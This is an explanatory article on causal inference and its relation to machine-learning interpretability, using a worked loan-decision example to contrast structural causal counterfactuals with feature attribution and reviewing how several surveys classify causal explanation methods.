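# Causality in Machine Learning and Causal Approaches to Interpretability: What the Surveys Cover and How Causal Explanations Differ from Feature Attribution

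## What causal inference and interpretability each try to answer

Causal inference is the study of the effects of interventions, such as whether a drug shortens an illness or a tax break raises sales. It uses statistical data and many statistical techniques, but data alone cannot answer its questions. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the field's three main frameworks, defines the subject partly by its need for assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics.

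Interpretability, also called explainable AI (XAI), is the study of why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. A model is a function fitted to data, often with so many parameters that nobody can tell from reading them why one loan applicant was approved and another rejected. Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1980s and have developed so many methods that the field relies on surveys of surveys, as Karimi (2026) complains in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*.

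Causal inference and interpretability both try to answer "why" questions. Saying that a loan was refused because of low savings implies a claim about what would have happened with higher savings. Causal inference has a mathematics for such claims, much of it developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Researchers developed most interpretability methods without it. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) describes how the two fields developed separately in computer science despite their common roots in philosophy.

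### A causal model of a loan decision

Suppose that a lender records two things about each applicant, income (X1) and savings (X2). Both count from the average applicant, so 0 is average and 2 is two units above it. People with more income save more, according to the equation

X2 = 0.5·X1 + U

where U stands for everything else that affects savings, from thrift to an inheritance. U averages 0 and is independent of income. The lender's model computes a score from savings alone, f = 4·X2, and the lender approves anyone who scores 16 or more. One applicant has income 2 and savings 3. Their score is 12, and the lender turns them down.

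Read as a claim about causes, the savings equation is part of a structural causal model (SCM). An SCM has four parts, in the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give:

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model (here U, and whatever determines income);
- the variables that the model accounts for (income, savings and the score);
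- a function for each of these, which computes its value from its direct causes and its background variables;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

In such an equation, the variables on the right determine the one on the left, not the reverse. Rearranging it to X1 = 2·(X2 − U) is valid algebra, but as a causal claim it would mean that people earn more because they have saved more.

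A causal graph represents an SCM without its functions. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here X1 → X2 → f, and the arrows never form a loop. Analysts can often draw the graph from their knowledge of a subject even when they don't know the exact equations.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) gives each level its own kind of formula.

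**Association** is the level of seeing. Its formula is P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where one observes x. For the lender, the average score of applicants with income 2 is

E[f | X1 = 2] = 4 · (0.5 · 2) = 4

because U averages 0 among them. Anyone with enough past records could find this number without a thought about causes. Pearl placed current machine learning on this level, since it fits functions to observed data. Bareinboim and colleagues put reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the results, one level higher.

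**Intervention** is the level of doing, and its formula is P(y | do(x)). The expression do(X = x) means that something outside the system sets X to x. To compute the result, one deletes the equation for X, writes the constant x in its place and leaves every other equation alone. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, who use a close relative of this loan example, describe the same step as surgery on the graph: it removes the arrows that point into X and keeps those that lead out of it. If some policy gave everyone an income of 2, savings would average 1, so

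E[f | do(X1 = 2)] = 4

Observing income and setting it give the same result here only because income's effect on savings is their only connection. Suppose instead that income has no effect on savings and that family wealth, W, raises both: X1 = W + V and X2 = W + V′, where V and V′ are separate background terms. Let W, V and V′ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Applicants with income 2 still have average savings of 1 and an average score of 4. But do(X1 = 2) now replaces the income equation without changing anything that determines savings, so average savings and the average score both stay at 0.

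Family wealth is a confounder in this second story, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even though neither causes the other. If income in the first story is normal with variance 2 and U is normal with variance 1.5, both stories imply the same joint distribution of income and savings, so more records would not reveal the confounder.

Confounding can reverse the apparent sign of an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients usually show a certain symptom, and doctors usually prescribe a drug to patients with that symptom. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug helps resistant patients and harms all the others, but it looks beneficial in the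 records because most of the people who take it are resistant.

**Counterfactuals** belong to the level of imagining. They are written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. As *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out, counterfactual questions are about a case that has already happened, while questions about interventions are usually about the future. For example, would the lender have approved this applicant if their income had been 4? Pearl's method for answering them takes three steps.

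1. *Abduction*: work out the background terms from what happened. Here U = 3 − 0.5·2 = 2, so the applicant has two units more in savings than their income would predict.
2. *Action*: replace the equation for income with X1 = 4.
3. *Prediction*: run the equations again with the same U. Savings come to 0.5·4 + 2 = 4, and the score to 16.

So the lender would have approved the loan. If everyone's income became 4, the average score would be only 8, because that average is over all values of U, whereas the counterfactual keeps this applicant's own value. The lower levels use the same procedure with a step missing. According to *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), the procedure computes associations if the action step is left out, and the effects of interventions if abduction is left out.

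The procedure involves a choice about what to hold fixed. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) explains that the real and imagined worlds share the same background conditions, and every difference between them comes from a changed equation. If this applicant's savings had been 4, their income would still have been 2, even though someone who only knew about the higher savings might guess a higher income. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that the three steps *define* the counterfactual, so there is no independent fact to check the answer against. The answer depends heavily on the details of the SCM, including how the background terms enter the equations.

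### Changing the world and changing an input

If someone changes the income field on the application from 2 to 4 but the applicant's job and bank balance stay the same, the model receives income 4 and savings 3. The score is still 4·3 = 12 because the lender's formula has no term for income.

| | If income causes savings | If family wealth causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of applicants whose income is 2 | 4 | 4 |
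| Average score if everyone's income became 2 | 4 | 0 |
| This applicant's score, had their income been 4 | 16 | 12 |
| This applicant's score with 4 typed into the income field | 12 | 12 |

Whether income mattered to the refusal depends on whether the question is about the person or the algorithm. If income causes savings, a higher income would have got this person the loan, but a higher number in the income field alone would not have. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses separate variables for a person's true features and for the numbers that go into the algorithm. The two sets normally have equal values, but an intervention on the numbers changes them without changing the person. Working out its effect requires no theory of how people come to have savings, only the assumption, which nobody disputes, that a program's inputs cause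 its output. The bottom row of the table therefore has the same entry twice.

Karimi distinguishes the world's structural causal model (SCM) from the model's SCM. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the world's SCM, while how a network's weights turn an application into a score is a question about the model's. The variables in the model's SCM are the network's layers and outputs, with the input as background. The two kinds of change give the same result when no other feature depends on the one that changes, as in the right-hand column. Real features such as income, debt, age and employment are rarely independent in this way.

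Most disputes about causal explanations of models stem from this difference. For example, when a model computes a score from savings alone, the difference determines whether to attribute part of the score to income, and whether to tell a rejected applicant that a better-paid job would help.

### What interpretability methods offer

There is no generally agreed definition of interpretability. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) collects several, including the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision and the degree to which a person can consistently predict what the model will decide. The lender's formula meets both standards for anyone who can multiply by four, but a person with long experience of a model could consistently predict its decisions without understanding what causes them.

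The methods that causal surveys call traditional or conventional interpretability fall into two groups. The first consists of models simple enough to read, such as short lists of rules, small decision trees and linear formulas with few terms. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) reproduces a scorecard that a critic of black-box models discussed as an alternative to COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. The scorecard adds one point each for at least two prior arrests, at least five prior arrests, an arrest under a local ordinance, and release between the ages of 18 and 24, and it subtracts one point for release at 40 or over. The second group consists of post-hoc explanations, which people produce after a model has been trained. A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one, either everywhere or near a single case. A saliency map highlights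 the pixels of an image to which the output is most sensitive. Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to a prediction.

Moraffah and colleagues argue that these methods consider only correlations and so cannot show what would have happened in a different situation. This is true of the world outside the model, but not of the model itself. LIME, a method for building local surrogates, alters the features of a case, runs the black box on each altered version and fits a simple model to the results. Those alterations are interventions on the model's inputs, and a lender who tried them on f would correctly learn that the income field has no effect. But the lender could not use this procedure to find the score of 16 that the applicant would have received after a raise had increased their savings.

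### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

The two fields differ in the same way in how they use the word "counterfactual". In interpretability, a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that changes the model's output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced the idea with the example of a lender that refused you a loan because your income was £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. Their definition holds all other variables constant, and they state that it does not rely on knowledge of the causal structure of the world.

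For the applicant with savings of 3, the nearest input that scores 16 has savings of 4 and the same income. This search starts from the wanted outcome and works back to an input, whereas a causal counterfactual starts from a changed cause and works forward to an outcome. The two also differ over what "all else equal" means. Wachter and colleagues keep the other *features* fixed, while Pearl's three steps keep the *background terms* fixed and let every feature downstream of the change move with it. "At £45,000 the answer would have been yes" sounds like a causal counterfactual, but it is the kind of claim the nearest-input search produces. Carloni and colleagues found the overlap confusing enough to adopt separate abbreviations for the two ideas.

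### Estimands and identifiability

The question "How does income affect the score?" is too vague to answer until someone names an estimand, which *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines as the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. Three possible estimands are the average score of people who have an income of 2, the average score if everyone were given that income, and the score this applicant would have received had they earned 4. A study that measures one of these has not necessarily measured the others. Medical statisticians have met the same problem, and *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) recommends three separate tasks: turn the research question into an estimand, ask whether the evidence could determine it, and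 only then estimate it from data.

The second task concerns identifiability, that is, whether the available evidence and assumptions fix the estimand or leave several answers possible. With records of income and savings and no assumption about what causes what, the effect of do(X1 = 2) is not identifiable, since 4 and 0 fit the records equally well. Assume that income causes savings and that the two share no common cause, and the answer is 4. If the lender suspects family wealth instead, and has measured it, there is a recipe that Pearl illustrates with non-experimental data on a drug, where the patients' gender affects both who takes it and who recovers:

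E[f | do(X1 = 2)] = Σ_w E[f | X1 = 2, W = w] · P(w)

In words, take the applicants with income 2, average their scores separately at each level of wealth, and weight each average by how common that level is in the whole population. In the wealth story, people of wealth w have average savings of w whatever they earn, and w averages 0, so the formula gives the correct answer of 0. (Pearl reserves the word "estimand" for a recipe of this sort, which turns a causal question into something computable from data.)

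Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that information from one level of the ladder almost never determines all the answers at the level above, meaning that an SCM drawn from any smooth probability distribution over SCMs has zero probability of being an exception. Causal inference is still possible because partial knowledge of the SCM, often just its graph, can supply what the data lack for a particular question.

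Even experiments are not enough to answer questions at the third level. Suppose that the savings equation holds up to an income of 3, and that above it the sign of U flips, so that X2 = 0.5·X1 − U. As long as U is distributed symmetrically around 0, savings at every income have the same distribution as before, both in the lender's records and in any experiment that assigns incomes at random. Yet the applicant with U = 2 would have had savings of 0 at an income of 4, and a score of 0 instead of 16. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves this limit with two SCMs that no experiment can distinguish but that give different answers about what would have happened to the same individual. Choosing between the two savings equations would require observing one person at one moment with two different incomes. Ruling out the reversed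 equation therefore relies on a judgement about how people save, namely that a thrifty person is unlikely to become a spendthrift once their income passes 3.

A computer program is easier to experiment on than a borrower. Anyone with access to the lender's model can run it twice on the same application, changing one number, and compare the outcomes. But it can still be hard to tell cause from correlation inside a large neural network. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a pattern of internal activity that predicts when a language model will refuse a request. The pattern may cause the refusals, or something earlier in the network may cause both. We cannot determine which from observation alone, just as the lender cannot determine from its records whether income or family wealth explains the savings.

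## What surveys of causal machine learning cover

Separating causes from correlations is difficult in every branch of machine learning, and most surveys of causality in the field are about problems other than interpretability. Some of the research they describe uses machine learning to answer causal questions, such as whether good reviews bring customers to a restaurant. Other research uses causal knowledge to build better models, such as an image classifier that recognises a cow even when it is on a beach. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in its title only for building better models, and covers the search for causes briefly, near the end.

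Two of the tasks in the table, effect estimation and causal discovery, use machine learning to find causes, while the other five use causal knowledge to improve machine learning.

| Task | Starting point | Goal | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect estimation | Records of a treatment, an outcome and other features | The size of the treatment's effect | The records include every confounder, or something that can make up for a missing one |
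| Causal discovery | Records of many variables | A causal graph, or a set of candidates | Usually, that no common cause is missing from the records |
| Invariant feature learning | Labelled examples from several environments | Features that predict the label in the same way everywhere | The environments differ only in things that do not determine the label |
| Causal representation learning | Raw data, such as pixels | The causal variables behind the data | Extra information, such as labels or before-and-after pairs, is enough to pick them out |
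| Causal generative modelling | Data, with a causal graph or labelled variables | New samples that show the result of a change | The graph or the labels are right |
| Causal fairness | A decision rule, a protected attribute such as race, and a causal model | A judgement on whether the attribute affects decisions unfairly | The causal model is right, and changing the attribute is a meaningful idea |
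| Causal reinforcement learning | Past actions and their rewards, or a chance to act | A good policy for choosing actions | The records show whatever influenced both the actions and the rewards |

### Using machine learning to find causes

*A Survey of Learning Causality with Data* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) uses the effect of Yelp ratings on restaurants as its running example. The treatment is a high rating on the review site, and the outcome is whether the restaurant is full. The type of restaurant is a confounder, because fast-food places tend to have lower ratings than high-end ones but more customers. Comparing all restaurants together would therefore understate the effect of a high rating. Comparing restaurants of the same type removes this error.

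Machine learning helps when the confounders are too numerous or complicated for such comparisons, for example when they include long texts. One popular method is double machine learning, which Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) describe in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*. One model predicts the treatment from the confounders, and another predicts the outcome. The analyst then estimates the effect from the residuals, the parts of the treatment and outcome that the models did not predict.

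The family-wealth version of the loan example, in which X1 = W + V and X2 = W + V′, shows why this works. Regressing savings on income gives a slope of 0.5, although income has no effect on savings. But if the lender has measured wealth, W is the best prediction of both income and savings, and the residuals are V and V′. These are independent, so regressing one on the other gives the true effect, 0.

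If nobody has measured the confounder, analysts can calculate bounds on the effect, or work out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn their conclusion. They can also look for an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment. In an example from Kaddour and colleagues, holidays raise both the price and the sales of airline tickets, so higher prices may seem to increase sales. Oil prices also change ticket prices, but they don't otherwise affect how many people want to fly. Analysts can therefore estimate the effect of ticket prices from how sales change when the oil price changes.

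Causal discovery tries to find the causal graph, which shows which variables affect which. Observed data on only two variables cannot determine the graph without further assumptions. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that European countries with more storks have higher birth rates. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both. Data on more variables can rule out some graphs, but often several remain.

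### Using causal knowledge to improve models

Most attempts to improve models with causal knowledge rely on the idea that causal relationships are more stable than correlations. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate it with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Stations at a higher altitude, A, have a lower average temperature, T. There are two ways to factor the joint distribution:

P(A, T) = P(A) · P(T | A) = P(T) · P(A | T)

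The two countries have stations at different altitudes, so P(A) differs between them. But the physics that makes high places cold is the same in both, so P(T | A) hardly changes. In the other factorisation, both terms differ between the countries. Schölkopf and colleagues generalise from such cases to a principle of independent causal mechanisms, which implies that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. They also hypothesise that small changes in the world usually affect only a few mechanisms at once. A model whose parts matched those mechanisms would need only a few of its parts updated after such a change.

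**Invariant feature learning** trains models to predict from features whose relationship to the label stays the same across environments. Photographs of cows usually show grass, so a classifier trained on them learns to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Kaddour and colleagues divide the factors behind an image into content, which determines the label, and style, such as the background. A model can learn to separate the two from photographs taken in several environments, provided that the environments differ only in style.

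A well-known method of this kind, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a feature map φ and a single classifier w that uses those features:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ φ), where w must be the best classifier for φ in every environment e

Here R_e is the average error in environment e. Suppose that 95% of the pictures with a cow-like outline show a cow in each of two environments, while 90% of the pictures with grass show a cow in one environment and only 60% in the other. A single classifier that relies on the outline can be the best in both environments, but one that relies on grass cannot, because the best probability to assign on seeing grass is 0.9 in one and 0.6 in the other.

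IRM often does no better than ordinary training. According to the studies Kaddour and colleagues cite, it works best when the causal relationships are linear and the training environments vary a great deal, and it can do worse without these conditions. It also needs more environments than there are dimensions of misleading features. Another problem arises when the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. A predictor that may use only the causes of the disease has to ignore the symptoms, and it may have no other features to use.

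Using only causal features also makes a credit score harder for applicants to game. Schölkopf and colleagues consider a person who could raise their score either by paying off debt or by moving to a richer neighbourhood. Paying off the debt probably makes them more likely to repay the next loan, but moving probably does not.

**Causal representation learning** deals with a problem that the methods so far mostly leave to the analyst, the choice of variables. A loan application has fields for income and savings, but a photograph has only pixels. Schölkopf and colleagues, who described this as an emerging field in 2021, treat the observed data as a mixture of unknown causal variables,

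X = G(S1, …, Sn)

and the task is to recover those variables and the causal links between them. In one of their illustrations, a finger moves and a cube falls. Many pixels change, but among the causal variables only the positions of the finger and the cube do. A representation in which few things change at once is therefore more likely to be the right one.

Ordinary data are not enough to recover causal variables, because infinitely many sets of variables could have produced the same distribution. The methods that Kaddour and colleagues compare therefore need additional information: CausalVAE needs labels for the causal variables, ILCM needs pairs of samples from before and after an intervention, and CITRIS needs sequences labeled with the variable changed at each step. The researcher also has to choose a level of detail. A causal model of every pixel might predict as well as a causal model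 of three objects, but a person could understand only the model of the objects. Researchers looking for meaningful variables in a neural network's activations face the same difficulties.

A large enough model trained on varied enough data might learn all this without help, and Schölkopf and colleagues concede that bigger models with bigger datasets can often do well on benchmarks that test models under changed conditions. But they argue that nobody can check in advance whether the data were varied enough, and that if they were not, a new kind of change could cause errors of any size. This argument concerns the worst case and leaves open how often large models encounter such cases.

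**Causal generative models** produce samples that show what a change would have done. CausalVAE, for example, edits photographs of faces with a version of Pearl's three steps. An encoder infers the background terms, the model recomputes the face's attributes after someone changes one, and a decoder draws the new face. These pictures can serve as extra training data, and in one comparison they improved a classifier more than ordinary generated pictures. However, Kaddour and colleagues found that almost none of the methods that learn the equations of a given graph had shown results for graphs with more than five variables.

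**Causal fairness** research starts from the problem that deleting a sensitive column does not remove the information in it. Kaddour and colleagues repeat the example of an imaginary start-up that predicts income from DNA. The company never asks about ancestry, but DNA encodes it, and ancestry correlates with income in countries such as the United States. Counterfactual fairness is a stricter standard, under which a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group.

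Whether refusing the loan is fair by this standard depends on the causal model. Suppose that discrimination at work cut the applicant's income from 4 to 2 and had no other direct effect. If income causes savings, the applicant would have had savings of 4 and a score of 16 in another group, so the refusal is unfair, even though the lender's formula contains neither group nor income. If income has no effect on savings, the score would still have been 12, and the refusal is fair. Kaddour and colleagues also leave open whether it makes sense to speak of intervening on a social category.

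**Causal reinforcement learning** matters most when an agent has to learn from records of what others did, because an agent that acts for itself already carries out interventions. Suppose doctors give an expensive treatment to very ill patients and a cheap one to fairly healthy patients. Even if the treatments work equally well, the records will show worse results for the expensive one, and an agent that does not know how ill the patients were would learn to avoid it.

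### How the surveys divide up these tasks

Guo and colleagues wrote their survey when the main question was what "big data" could do for causal inference. They arranged it by type of data, with separate methods for tables of features, treatments and outcomes, for the same tables with an instrument, and for time series. Readers can therefore look up which causal questions their own data could answer. The survey links causal inference to supervised and semi-supervised learning, domain adaptation, and reinforcement learning, but not to interpretability.

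The paper by Schölkopf and colleagues is both a survey and a research programme. It ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. Statistical models, which only predict under unchanged conditions, rank lowest, followed by causal models and then physical models made of differential equations. The paper focuses mainly on how models can work under new conditions. It mentions explanation mostly in passing, for instance when it says that a meaningful representation might be one that is robust, explainable or fair.

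Kaddour and colleagues were the first of these groups to give explanation its own chapter. They group methods by the problem each one addresses, under five headings: supervised learning, generative modelling, explanations, fairness and reinforcement learning. The chapter on explanations takes up 15 of about 190 pages, compared with more than 40 for reinforcement learning.

Two surveys from the mid-2020s are broader introductions. One of them, *Causality from Bottom to Top* (Weinberg, Premebida and Faria, 2024; published in *Machine Learning* in 2025), reviews five decades of research and applications from medicine to advertising. It compares five approaches by the data and assumptions each requires. Difference-in-differences, for example, compares how a treated and an untreated group change over time, and assumes that their trends would have been parallel without the treatment.

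Weinberg and colleagues give explanation a small part in their history, listing LIME and Shapley values as developments of the 2010s. They warn that these explanations are about the model and not necessarily about the phenomenon it describes, and that SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, can mislead people about both. They are less cautious when they argue that causality earns trust because it is intuitive, since intuitive causal claims can be wrong. For example, it is intuitive that income causes savings, but this is wrong if family wealth explains both.

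*Beyond correlations* (Chauhan, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) is a review for AI researchers who are new to causality. It is organised around four questions: what causality is, why AI needs it, what makes causal reasoning hard, and where research is heading. The review presents interpretability as a reason to care about causality. It lists superficial explanations among the faults of AI based on correlations, along with bias and poor performance when conditions change or someone intervenes.

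### Kaddour and colleagues on explanations

The chapter on explanations in Kaddour and colleagues also uses a rejected loan applicant as its example. It compares six methods, four of which are forms of feature attribution:

- CXPlain trains a second model to estimate how much each feature reduces the first model's error.
- Generative causal explanations learn a few hidden factors, such as colour and shape, and measure which of them change the output.
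- Asymmetric Shapley values and causal Shapley values are two ways to take account of causal relationships between the features.

The other two, counterfactual explanations and algorithmic recourse, are contrastive, meaning they describe a different case with a better outcome. Algorithmic recourse finds the easiest set of actions that would lead to acceptance, taking into account how those actions affect other features.

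These methods are causal in different senses. CXPlain requires only running the model with and without a feature, whereas algorithmic recourse requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances. Kaddour and colleagues recognize both senses, writing that causal explanations may account for the mechanics of the model or for the process that generated the data.

All six methods explain single predictions and are meant to work for any type of model. The chapter leaves out explanations of a model's overall behaviour, as well as methods designed for one type of model, such as saliency maps for neural networks. It therefore does not cover causal experiments on a network's internal parts.

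One of the five open problems Kaddour and colleagues name is how to combine attribution with contrastive explanations. They imagine a loan applicant who learns that a higher income would get them the loan and changes jobs to earn more. The change resets their years of employment to zero, and the model rejects them again. An attribution score could have shown whether years of employment mattered, and so could a causal model in which changing jobs affects both features.

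Three of the other problems are practical. The time needed to compute exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of features, and searching for a realistic counterfactual can be just as intractable. Models and their users change over time, but most explanation methods assume a fixed model. An attacker who collects enough explanations may also be able to copy the model or find out whether a certain person's data were used to train it.

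The last problem is that two goals can conflict. Similar people should receive similar explanations, and anyone who follows an explanation should get a better result. Kaddour and colleagues cite a proof that, for any measure of benefit, there is a model for which no attribution method achieves both.

For example, suppose that a model accepts anyone whose feature x is at most −1 or at least 1, and that people can change x by no more than 1. Someone at −0.1 can succeed only by moving down, and someone at 0.1 only by moving up. If the advice changes smoothly between them, it must be zero at some point, and a person there gets no direction even though they could gain acceptance.

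Kaddour and colleagues discuss whether the causal model behind an explanation is correct separately from the five problems. They treat this question as part of an unavoidable drawback of causal methods, which depend on assumptions that data often cannot test.

### Surveys since the rise of language models

Kaddour and colleagues devote 11 pages of their survey to natural language, one of several areas of application they cover. Once people could ask a language model causal questions in plain words, whole surveys on the subject appeared. Frauen and colleagues distinguish research on whether language models can reason about causes from their own topic, the use of causal inference to build and evaluate language models.

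The main example is a router, a program that sends each user's query to one of several models. If it sends the hardest queries to the largest model, that model may appear to perform worst in the logs. The developer needs to know how well each model would have done if it had received all the queries. This is an effect-estimation problem in which the query is the confounder.

More data will not always help. If an automatic judge favours long answers and there are no human ratings to correct it, collecting more of its verdicts gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Frauen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training data, human feedback, multi-agent systems, and evaluation. They also warn that adding causal methods to a model's training will not automatically teach it to reason about causes.

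*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026), which addresses whether language models can reason about causes, compares nine surveys from 2024 and 2025. Seven deal at least partly with causal discovery or effect estimation. The other two cover generating counterfactual text and detecting causal links between events in a text. The paper focuses instead on causes in particular situations, such as whether smoking caused one patient's lung cancer.

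The surveys distinguish three kinds of question: which causes a text states or implies, what would happen if someone took a certain action, and what would have happened if something had been different. These resemble the levels of Pearl's ladder, but an "intervention" here is only an action described in words, not a change to the process that generates the data, so a model could answer correctly by recalling how similar stories usually go.

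The test results are mixed. In an evaluation from 2023, GPT models often reported causal links that did not exist, perhaps because people rarely write that one event did *not* cause another. By 2025, models including DeepSeek, GPT and Claude were very accurate at choosing the cause of an event in a short passage, but did much worse at estimating the strength of causal links in long documents. Zhao and colleagues caution that many of the tests are multiple-choice and most draw on sources such as Wikipedia and news stories, so high scores may not carry over to medical records or legal cases.

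In this literature, "explanation" usually means a model's written account of why one event led to another, not of why the model gave its answer. Zhao and colleagues come closest to interpretability when they discuss failures in teams of AI agents, where researchers try to find the agent and the step that made a task go wrong. One project, AgenTracer, builds examples for this purpose by inserting faults into the agents' work and by replaying failed runs with changes, both of which are interventions on the AI system itself.

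## How surveys of causal interpretability divide the field

Kaddour and colleagues devoted one chapter to causal methods for explaining models. Several other surveys from 2020 onwards also classify these methods, most of them as their main subject, but they disagree on how. Some classify by technique, and others by underlying theory or by what an experimenter has to change. As a result, a method that one survey counts as causal can appear in another as the conventional approach that causal methods should replace.

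### Causal methods as a rival to conventional ones

The two earliest surveys, both from 2020, are one by Moraffah and colleagues and *Causality Learning* by Xu, Duong and colleagues. In both, the authors chose which papers to cover without following a fixed search procedure.

Moraffah and colleagues turn the levels of Pearl's ladder into levels of interpretability, the second for "what if" questions and the third for "why" questions. They place conventional methods mainly on the lowest level and divide causal research into four categories:

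- methods that estimate the effect of a model's components on its output;
- methods that generate counterfactual explanations;
- causal approaches to fairness;
- the use of interpretability to check causal relationships that someone has found in data.

The methods in the first category treat the network itself as an SCM. One of them, by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, sets a neuron x_i to a value α and computes

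effect = E[y | do(x_i = α)] − baseline

where the baseline is the average of the first term over the values that the neuron can take. The lender's model has no hidden neurons, but the formula also works for inputs. Setting the savings field to 3 gives everyone a score of 12. The baseline is 0, because savings average 0, so the effect is 12. For the income field the effect is always 0.

To make the calculation practical, Chattopadhyay and colleagues reduce the network's SCM to its input and output layers. Their method gives each input a score, as SHAP does, yet Moraffah and colleagues class SHAP as conventional. Other methods in the category examine the network's internal units. In networks that generate images, Bau and colleagues looked for units whose activity matched a type of object in the picture, then forced those units on or off to see whether the object appeared or vanished.

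Moraffah and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations are subject to the "Rashomon effect", meaning that several can be true at once. If the lender's formula also counted income, either a higher income or higher savings might have been enough for approval, so neither low income nor low savings would be the only reason for the refusal.

The fairness category includes a method for dividing a disparity between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts. If discrimination at work lowers people's income and therefore their savings, all of its effect on their scores is indirect, because the lender's formula does not include their group. The fourth category uses explanations to support causal research. Only the first two categories therefore consist of ways to explain a model.

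The boundary between conventional and causal methods is also hard to draw. Moraffah and colleagues classify influence functions as conventional, but these functions estimate how a prediction would change if one example were deleted from the training data and the model retrained. By the survey's own definition, that answers a "what if" question.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that conventional methods deal with association, not causation, and they have similar trouble separating conventional methods from causal ones. They call CXPlain, one of the attribution methods in Kaddour and colleagues' chapter, conventional in their introduction and causal later on. They divide causal methods into methods for deep neural networks, post-hoc methods, and visualisation.

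The post-hoc group contains counterfactual explanations and "causal feature learning". Some causal feature learning methods look for a Markov blanket, a set of features that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the target. The Markov blanket describes the data, and a model trained on that data may not use the same features. For example, if income affects whether people repay loans, a search of a lender's records might put income in the Markov blanket of repayment even if the lender's model doesn't use income.

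The visualisation group consists of partial dependence plots and a variant that draws a separate line for each case. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output as one feature, x_S, takes different values while the other features, X_C, keep the values they have in the records:

f̂(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)]

For the lender, this gives a line with a slope of 4 for savings and a flat line for income. Zhao and Hastie, who proposed reading such plots causally, require a causal graph as well as an accurate model, because the plot's formula has the same form as Pearl's adjustment formula, with the other features in place of family wealth. This adjustment is correct for savings, because income comes before savings. If income causes savings, the adjustment is wrong for income, because it averages over savings, through which income affects the score. Moraffah and colleagues put the same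 plots in their category for model components, although the plots reveal nothing about a model's internal parts.

Xu and colleagues add that these methods are extremely difficult to evaluate because there are hardly any data for which the true causal effects are known. Some researchers instead asked 120 people to judge explanations of an AI agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Xu and colleagues list three measures for counterfactual explanations: how close the suggested cases are to the original, how much they differ from one another, and how few features they change. Suggestions that do well on all three could still be useless to a real applicant.

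### Systematic reviews and their search terms

The next two surveys followed stated rules for choosing papers. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou and colleagues (2021) used PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews, and topic modelling, which groups papers by the words they share. They included papers on causality, counterfactuals or causability in explainable AI, and on the field's main algorithms, but excluded papers on causal machine learning or on causality in general, and any that offered no algorithm for explanation. Their topic map showed a clear link between artificial intelligence and causality but little work connecting causal relations to explainable AI.

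Causability, a word modelled on "usability", is the degree to which an explanation gives a person causal understanding. It depends on the recipient as well as the model. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that savings have a weight of 4 and income has none, which is a complete and accurate account of the formula. If income does cause savings, an applicant who concludes from this that a better-paid job would not help has formed a false causal belief.

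Chou and colleagues classify counterfactual algorithms by their underlying theory. They conclude that the algorithms that work with any type of model have no basis in a formal theory of causation and so cannot provide causability. They also argue that popular explanation methods produce spurious correlations instead of cause-and-effect relationships. Their assessment is harsher than those in the 2020 surveys, which treated counterfactual explanations as one of the main causal methods.

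The part about theory is right for the method of Wachter and colleagues, who said that it does not rely on the causal structure of the world. But "spurious" is too strong, because raising the savings field to 4 does make the lender's model return 16. A classification of algorithms also cannot show whether an explanation gives people causal understanding, because that is a question about people.

Carloni and colleagues sorted papers by how they relate causality to explainable AI, and found three perspectives:

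- Critics see the lack of causality as a major limitation of AI and of the methods for explaining it.
- A second group uses explainable AI to find causal hypotheses worth testing. If a saliency map for a model that detects a disease keeps highlighting one kind of cell, for example, a biologist might run an experiment on those cells.
- In the third perspective, causality is the basis for explanation. Some of these papers borrow causal concepts to improve explanations, some use counterfactuals, and some treat access to a causal model as an explanation in itself.

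Karimi's claim that explainable AI is "causality in disguise" extends the third perspective to the whole field.

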